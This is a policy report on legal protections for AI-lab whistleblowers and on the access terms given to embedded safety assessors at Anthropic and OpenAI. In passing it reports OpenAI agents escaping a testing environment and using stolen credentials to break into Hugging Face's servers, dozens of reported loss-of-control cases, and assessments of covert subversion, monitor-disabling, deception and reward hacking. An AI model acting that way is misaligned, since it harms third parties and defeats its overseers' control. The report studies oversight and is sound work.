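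An employee who can't get permission, or is afraid to ask, may be able to make a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law forbids her employer to punish her for making. If her employer punishes her anyway, she will have to bring a case against a company with far more money, probably while out of work. She also has to judge in advance whether the law covers her report, which can be hard even for a lawyer.

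Suppose instead that she tells a friend at AISI over dinner, without permission, that a safety test went badly. The conversation might not meet the conditions of any whistleblower law. Even if the information is true and AISI badly needs it, her employer can fire her and may sue her for breach of confidence. American trade-secrets law gives immunity to someone who reveals a secret to an official in confidence, but only if the official is American and the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

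### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Much of the current law on AI whistleblowers, and most of the proposals, grew out of a dispute at OpenAI in May 2024. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the company was pressing departing employees to agree never to criticise it, even on the basis of public facts, or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press reported on the agreements, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

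In June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help them because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

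That summer, whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, made no exception for reports of securities violations, and forced them to give up any reward for such reports. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley raised the complaint with Sam Altman in August, days after five other senators had asked how OpenAI would keep its safety promises, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

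The law that had let OpenAI write such terms remained in place after its promise. California has since barred developers in the state from using contracts to stop employees from making disclosures that state law protects. A developer there can still use a contract to stop an employee from giving the same information to a journalist, or probably to AISI.

### American law

Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule, published in eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, also allows SEC staff to talk to an employee without her company's lawyers' consent if she has approached them. No equivalent rule covers conversations with CAISI.

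The SEC has applied the rule broadly. According to the National Law Review, it treated one employer as having impeded reports because the employer required departing staff to state that they had filed no complaint with a federal agency as a condition of severance pay. The SEC has also applied the rule to conduct that involved no contract. Cooley PubCo (2022) describes a case in which an executive at NS8 cut an employee's access to the company's systems and allegedly got into the employee's work computer, and the chief executive then fired the employee. The SEC found that the executive had broken the rule.

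But an employee who wants to report a dangerous model to the SEC must be able to point to a possible securities violation. She might have one if the company told investors that its safeguards worked when internal tests showed otherwise. If the company has told investors nothing false, the rule won't help her. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect her from retaliation if her employer's shares trade publicly. That protection also depends on fraud or a breach of securities rules.

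California's SB 53 deals with AI directly and protects "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53, and they may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law. In either case, they need reasonable cause to believe what they report. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, lets them report to the attorney general, "a federal authority", a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem.

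If a developer fires a covered employee and she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This meets the 2024 letter's request for a channel to the board, but not its request for one to an independent organisation.

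It is unclear exactly which employees SB 53 covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few people on a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. Winshell (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025) blames late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies. An older California law lets every employee report suspected violations of law, now including violations of SB 53, to a government agency. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that her company had published misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but might have no protection if she reported the risk itself.

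Neither law protects contractors, although developers often use them to test safeguards. The labour commissioner can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. An employee's lawsuit could cost the company considerably more, since she could claim damages and the court could award her legal fees.

SB 53 also doesn't say which agencies count as a federal authority. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether even a member of Congress qualifies. CAISI probably qualifies because it is part of the Commerce Department, but it can't order a company to act on a report. AISI is not a federal authority on any ordinary reading.

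Congress has been considering a wider law since May 2025. Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would protect employees, contractors and former staff who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who won her case would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme, which Bullock and Arnold say had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025.

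The bill would protect reports to the attorney general, regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. CAISI is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency, so a developer could argue that the bill doesn't cover reports to CAISI. An employee would be safer reporting to her senator, though the senator would probably need CAISI's help to understand the report. Congress could fix this by adding CAISI to the list.

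Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a vote to bring the Senate's defence bill to the floor failed 50 to 46, and POGO (2026), a watchdog group, wrote in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. The negotiators would then have to add the amendment themselves. If neither route works, the bill will lapse in early January.

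### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and no contract can waive its protections. If an employer dismisses someone after she reports a breach, the employer must prove it had other grounds. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the AI Act.

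The AI Office opened an online reporting channel for such breaches in November 2025. An employee can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and officials can send her questions without learning who she is. The anonymity matters because the company decides who answers a formal request for information. A researcher who thinks her company's answer was misleading could use the channel to tell officials which test the answer left out.

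The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. Californian law doesn't protect disclosures to the press. But courts in EU countries enforce the directive through national employment law, so it gives an engineer in San Francisco very little protection. She could still report through the AI Office's channel, but she would be relying on anonymity for protection.

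Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure even if no one has broken a rule. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of failure, one of which is that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. Danger to one person is enough, whereas SB 53 requires a risk to more than fifty. Contract terms that forbid a protected disclosure are void, and compensation is uncapped if an employer dismisses a worker for making one.

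An appeal tribunal has read "likely", in another part of the same section, as meaning more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a one-in-twenty chance of helping someone cause a massacre might fail that test, though she could argue that a chance of that size already endangers people. Legislators probably had faulty brakes and unsafe hospitals in mind, and I don't think anyone can say with confidence how a tribunal would apply the law to a frontier model.

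A worker can always report to her employer. To report outside the company on fairly easy terms, she must go to a "prescribed person", a person or body that ministers have officially listed for particular subjects. The list includes the data protection and communications regulators and the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit covers risks to the public from people's work and might include a dangerous model. It also includes members of the House of Commons, for matters within another listed body's remit. AISI was not on the list in 2025, and the BIST Committee's call in November 2026 for protected whistleblowing channels suggests that workers still lack a suitable channel.

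A report to AISI could still qualify for protection, but on stricter terms. The worker would have to believe that her information was substantially true, and act reasonably and not for personal gain. Normally, she would also need to have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The rules are looser if the failure is exceptionally serious. An engineer who has to work through these conditions before calling AISI may well decide not to call. Ministers could make this much simpler by adding AISI to the list, which needs only secondary legislation, not a full AI bill.

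### A serious danger that breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose safety tests find that a new model can, with some jailbreaking, plan cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. Writing in 2025, before SB 53, they doubted that an employee who reported this to the government would have any remedy if the company fired her.

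SB 53 would give her only limited help because the damage falls well short of the law's $1 billion threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but LawAI points out that it excludes attacks that a person directs, however large. The law might not even cover the company's false statement, because it bans false statements about catastrophic risks and this risk may not legally be one.

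The table applies each law to this case. It assumes that the employee works where the law applies and has good evidence.

| Law | Does it protect a report of the danger? | Does it protect a report made to an institute? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only if the company may have misled investors | No, only to the SEC |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not, below the threshold | CAISI probably; AISI probably not |
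| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Yes | CAISI uncertain; AISI no |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if the company broke the AI Act | The AI Office, yes |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone | AISI, on stricter conditions |

The EU does better here because the AI Act itself requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored this danger would probably be breaking the Act, so an employee could report it as an ordinary breach. The American bill would get a similar result by protecting reports of danger directly. Its standard, a "substantial and specific" danger, has protected federal employees who make such reports for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required the danger to be an imminent catastrophe.

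If a looser standard let any worry about a future model justify handing over its design, a disgruntled employee could give away a developer's valuable secrets under the guise of a warning. The bill reduces this risk by requiring the danger to be specific and by protecting only reports made within the company or to officials, who can keep the information confidential. Bullock and Arnold accept that it would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, or any disclosure to the media or a watchdog group. Many of the warnings in the 2024 letter were of roughly that kind.

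### The OpenAI dismissals

On about 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute arose partly from an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were seeking information they needed for a task, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

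*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, six days of access for METR's investigation. Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the researchers, said he had raised concerns inside the company that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property.

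METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni talked to Greenblatt about a separate matter, a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised these discussions and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

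On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about a new technique in OpenAI's Astra model that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source, and its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account. The investigators found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings.

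The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details of what he had said or when. Balesni said that on his exit call OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Both said company leaders had cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

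Wang said OpenAI told her she was losing her job for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

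In a public statement on 9 October, which the Financial Express printed in full, OpenAI said that the three dismissed employees had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also said that Signal was not an approved app, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

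Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or what the further breach of trust was. The researchers say they never got a written explanation either. A company may have good legal reasons to keep quiet about former employees. But since all three have given their own accounts in public, OpenAI could probably say which rule each broke without revealing a trade secret.

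### If they had spoken to an institute

METR is a private organisation, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote on X (quoted by Nolan) that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he reserved judgement on the dismissals. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the case as proof that voluntary oversight fails, since OpenAI had promised openness to evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing information with them. That goes further than the evidence, because OpenAI could sincerely want assessors to see some things and not others. But it has to make that boundary clear to its staff, and the three say it hadn't.

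SB 53 might have protected Korbak if he had said the same things to CAISI. He was probably a covered employee, because he worked on safety and helped with the investigation, and CAISI is probably a federal authority. If he had told CAISI that OpenAI's agents were escaping its control in ways that could kill more than fifty people, and had reasonable grounds to think so, OpenAI would have had to prove in court that it would have fired him anyway. It might have pointed to the unapproved app, but it would have had to produce evidence, which it hasn't done in public.

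Korbak's actual conversations may have been much more ordinary. The researchers' letter said he had communicated with the assessors to build trust during the investigation. Whistleblower laws are designed for accusations, but most of what an institute wants from a developer's staff is technical help. An engineer who explains to CAISI how to read a log, or which records to ask for next, is not reporting a danger or a violation, so SB 53 would not protect that conversation. Grassley's bill would protect it only if the conversation were part of an investigation by Congress, the Justice Department or an "appropriate regulatory or law enforcement agency".

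He would have had even less protection if he had spoken to AISI. SB 53 would not cover a Californian employee who told British officials about a catastrophic risk, because those officials are not on its list of recipients. The older state law refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying the country, but a court would probably take it to mean an American one. If he had worked in London, British law could have protected a warning to AISI, under the stricter conditions for bodies that aren't on the official list.

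His safest choice would have been California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whom SB 53 names as a recipient. Bonta's office sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in the same week as the dismissals, and the older state law also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident and what Bonta described as about 80 cases of loss of control. Bonta has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, but they have far more experience testing frontier models.

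Rule 21F-17 would have applied if the conversations had been with the SEC about a possible securities violation. Given how the SEC treated the executive at NS8, demanding to see an employee's messages with SEC staff might well have counted as impeding her. No such rule protects messages to AISI or CAISI.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The three researchers made the same claim in their letter and added that employees no longer knew which activities OpenAI permitted. These claims are plausible but come second-hand from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI replied that its staff have spirited and critical debates about safety every day and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. That doesn't settle the matter either, because employees can argue freely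 with one another and still be afraid to talk to outsiders.

Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of their contacts with outsiders before and after the dismissals. OpenAI's directors are better placed to judge the effect, since SB 53 entitles them to see reports from the anonymous internal channel every quarter. A sharp fall in reports after October would be worrying, though a rise could mean either that staff trusted the channel or that they no longer dared to speak openly. Institutes could also track how often a developer's engineers volunteer information.

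The letter, as quoted by the AI blog thezvi, asked OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would let employees speak freely within known limits and let the company enforce those limits without seeming to punish dissent.

### What developers tell their staff

Developers' published policies deal mainly with complaints. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, acknowledges employees' right to report to government agencies. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing catastrophic risks, provided for anonymous internal reports and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Both policies help an employee who believes that something has gone wrong, but not an engineer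 who simply wants to answer an official's question.

The companies have become more specific about what staff may discuss with outside assessors. In October Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories it considered too likely to leak, such as model architectures. OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is stricter, at least for Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's approach is easier for a junior engineer to follow, because she has to remember only what she can't discuss.

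No developer appears to have published comparable rules for its staff's everyday contact with AISI or CAISI. The secret agreements with the institutes may contain such rules, but an engineer who hasn't seen them would have to ask her employer before answering an official's call.

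## On what terms do outside assessors question a developer's staff?

METR, Apollo Research and other private assessors have published more than either institute about how they may question a developer's staff. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host embedded assessors, who work temporarily inside the company with access to some of its systems and people. The agreements differ most over who chooses the interviewees and whether an assessor may publish what an employee says. An AISI official who wanted to interview an engineer would have to settle the same points.

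### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Inspectors have long worked on site at banks, nuclear plants and meat packers, but the practice is new to AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first case to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The second was that summer's short inquiry at OpenAI into the Hugging Face attack.

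In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He argued that they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the heads of xAI and Microsoft, expressed general support. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said such access would let evaluators observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

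On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. A developer should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which should receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he described the approach as corporate "self-policing".

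The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed some with the White House in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December requirement for an auditor by signing a contract.

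The accord asks for much less than Amodei and Altman had pledged. An auditor might assess a developer's controls from documents and a few meetings with managers, and none of the four layers includes employee-like access. When OpenAI announced its own assessors in November, it said their work supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi accepted that this was plausible but pointed out that OpenAI hadn't mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

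### The October and November agreements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices.

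METR is the only assessor in the top tier of a three-tier system. Assessors in the bottom tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. These terms apply to SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. Anthropic seems to have loosened its terms since, at least for METR.

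OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

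Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) among the behaviours those tests should catch. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies how models work internally. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its job is closer to technical consulting than to an audit.

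The table compares the three agreements with the most public detail.

| Clause | Anthropic–METR | OpenAI–Apollo | OpenAI–Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert subversion | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 |
| Systems | Similar to risk assessment staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Selected models, test results and safety documents |
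| Interviewees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects them | OpenAI approves them in advance |
| Private interviews | METR has asked for them | Unclear | Unclear |
| Approval to publish | Not needed | Attestation needed for what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No public results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories | Confidential material, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Unclear |
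| Payment by the developer | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Reporting a refusal | METR may dispute redactions in public | Apollo may report a refused attestation | Unclear |

### What the clauses protect and what they can hide

A narrow scope gives assessors a question they can answer in the time available. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims the developer makes. One of the four claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It is easier to see what would count against that claim than against a general statement that a company is careful. But a problem outside the four claims may go unreported. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something less expansive.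 If METR finds nothing wrong in the largest training run, that won't show whether a smaller run led another model to misbehave.

Short visits take less of a developer's staff time and expose fewer secrets, but they give employees little time to learn whether they can trust the assessor, and the company can prepare for them. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic compares its arrangement to placing examiners permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A permanent team can watch a difficult launch from beginning to end, but it may become too sympathetic to the employees it sees every day.

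The excluded systems can also matter to safety. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to keep its model architecture from outsiders, but a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If a developer changed its architecture so that a model did more of its reasoning without writing it down, METR could observe that the written reasoning had become less informative, but might not be able to find out why or whether the next model would be worse.

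At OpenAI, none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack. Slack contains a lot of irrelevant and private conversation, and perhaps secrets from projects the assessors have no need to see. But it might also contain exchanges that staff would leave out of a formal report, such as an engineer asking why a test keeps failing and being told that nobody has time to fix it.

OpenAI's choice of interviewees can bias a finding even if everyone tells the truth. The company might offer the manager who designed a safeguard and can explain it best, rather than the engineer who keeps finding ways round it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots", as Boise State Public Radio reports. Assessors need to meet people they wouldn't have thought to ask for, and a list approved in advance makes this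 less likely. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others.

METR called for private interviews on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. An employee will probably be more careful if her manager is in the room or reads the notes afterwards. In a private interview, the developer can't correct a mistake or stop her from revealing an unrelated secret, but it could check the draft report for both problems without learning who said what. If only three people worked on a test, though, a private interview won't hide the source of a complaint about it.

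The most direct way for a developer to keep secrets out of a report is to require its approval before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed extracts from contracts that required earlier assessors to submit their work for the company's written approval before publishing it. The contracts also made their own terms confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical reports were published under this arrangement, but readers could not tell what assessors had wanted to include and couldn't.

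Redaction is less drastic, if readers know about it. When METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026, their researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the assessors couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

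METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents inside four developers, shows a better method. METR states at the start that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they have the word of an assessor that has read the redacted text. METR had also reviewed the redactions in a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged them justified on balance, which makes it more believable when it calls a redaction unjustified.

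Payment is a problem because an assessor may want the next contract. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. That removes the most direct pressure, but a company can still choose not to rehire a critic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

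METR takes no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists AISI among METR's funders, alongside private donors and philanthropic organisations. In August METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so an assessor can work on a large scale without a developer's fees, though most other assessors don't have that kind of support.

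### One skipped test under Apollo's terms

An engineer on OpenAI's approved list might tell Apollo that her team skipped a test because a launch was two days away. If the test would have checked whether a model tries to disable its monitoring when it thinks nobody is watching, her account would bear directly on another of Apollo's four claims, that strong tests do not elicit subversion.

Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because the employee may be wrong, perhaps not knowing that another team ran the test a week later, and a request for attestation makes the company check.

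If OpenAI attests that the team skipped the test, Apollo can publish the fact. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, such as how the test works, but may not ask for cuts simply because the finding is embarrassing. They might still disagree about the wording. For example, OpenAI might confirm that the team "deferred" the test but not that it did so to meet a launch date. That statement would be accurate but would leave out what the engineer thought most important. Apollo would do better to report that OpenAI refused to confirm the reason.

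If OpenAI declines to attest to the engineer's statement, Apollo can't repeat it. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The usefulness of that report depends on how much Apollo can reveal about the statement's subject. If Apollo wrote "OpenAI declined to attest to one statement about testing", readers couldn't tell whether a test was skipped, the engineer was mistaken or a lawyer objected to the wording. "OpenAI declined to confirm that it ran its test for disabled monitoring" would give them a good idea of what happened, so OpenAI would have a reason to object to it. The quoted terms don't specify which of these sentences Apollo could publish.

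Apollo can avoid the problem if it finds its own evidence. OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant evaluation results, so Apollo could look for the test there. A schedule that lists the test and a log that marks it as cancelled would probably be enough for Apollo to publish the finding without an attestation. An empty folder would be weaker evidence, since the results might be somewhere else. The message in which the team agreed to drop the test might be on Slack, where Apollo can't look. Apollo could also run the test itself, but that would show how the model behaves, not whether OpenAI had skipped the test.

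If Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI will know that somebody has talked, and if only a few people on the approved list knew about the test, the company could easily guess who. So Apollo should search the records first and ask for an attestation only if it finds nothing. After the October dismissals, an engineer might reasonably want Apollo to promise this before she says anything.

### Does this meet the pledge?

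The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October all say that the November terms fall short of what Altman promised and make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised continued, employee-like access, and Balesni wrote that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

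The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, but people outside it have made similar objections. It seemed to Von Arx that only two of the four assessors were allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company can withhold information from Apollo, citing technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Thezvi objected that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding in Amodei's proposal. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, called the work with METR extremely narrow but considered the agreements a reasonable first step.

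OpenAI says it developed its procedures with the assessors to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. The company told NPR that the industry has no standards for embedded assessment yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. According to ITPro, the assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased checkpoints if their work requires it. Most outside testers have had far less access.

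Letting outside assessors question a developer's staff carries a real security risk. An assessor who learns a valuable training method will still know it when she leaves, and she might later work for a competitor. Hackers also target assessors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

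Security explains some of OpenAI's restrictions better than others. Company laptops, a secure office, confidentiality agreements and limits on whom an assessor may work for next all reduce the risk of a leak, and OpenAI's procedures include several of these, such as cooling-off periods. Once these measures are in place, requiring approval for each interviewee adds fairly little protection for trade secrets, though it does a good deal to shield OpenAI from unwelcome opinions. Employees don't normally need permission to ask a colleague about a test, so "employee-like" is a poor description of Apollo's access. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to employee access, even though they exclude model architecture, and they make it harder for OpenAI to argue that security requires an approved list of interviewees.

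### What an institute could borrow

AISI and CAISI could adopt most of the better terms without new legislation, if developers agreed. The most useful is the rule on refusals that Charnock and colleagues propose, under which developers give assessors any additional information they ask for unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they must share. An institute could apply this rule to people as well as documents. It would name the engineers it wanted to interview, and the developer would have to explain any objection.

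An institute could also ask for private interviews and adopt a stricter version of Apollo's attestation clause. The developer would have, say, ten working days to confirm or dispute a statement. If it didn't respond, the institute could treat that as a refusal and describe the subject of the statement in its report. An institute could also say whether redactions affect its conclusions, as METR does, with almost no extra effort.

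Payment is simpler for a public body, since the developer isn't its client. An institute could also pay for other assessors' work, as AISI already does with METR. That would be a small version of the government funding Anthropic says it would prefer. Cooling-off periods would be harder to adopt, because both institutes struggle to match private salaries, and a one-year ban on joining a developer after leaving might put off the people they most want to hire.

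State secrecy makes some of the terms harder to apply. An official who tests a model with classified information may be unable to tell an engineer why she is asking a question, and the engineer may answer a different one. The company and the government would also each redact the published report to protect their own secrets. Readers should at least know which side asked for each cut, so that they don't blame a developer for a passage that an intelligence agency removed, or the reverse, though in some cases even that may reveal too much. And an institute's right to report a refusal is of little use if its own government won't let it publish, as happened to CAISI in June.

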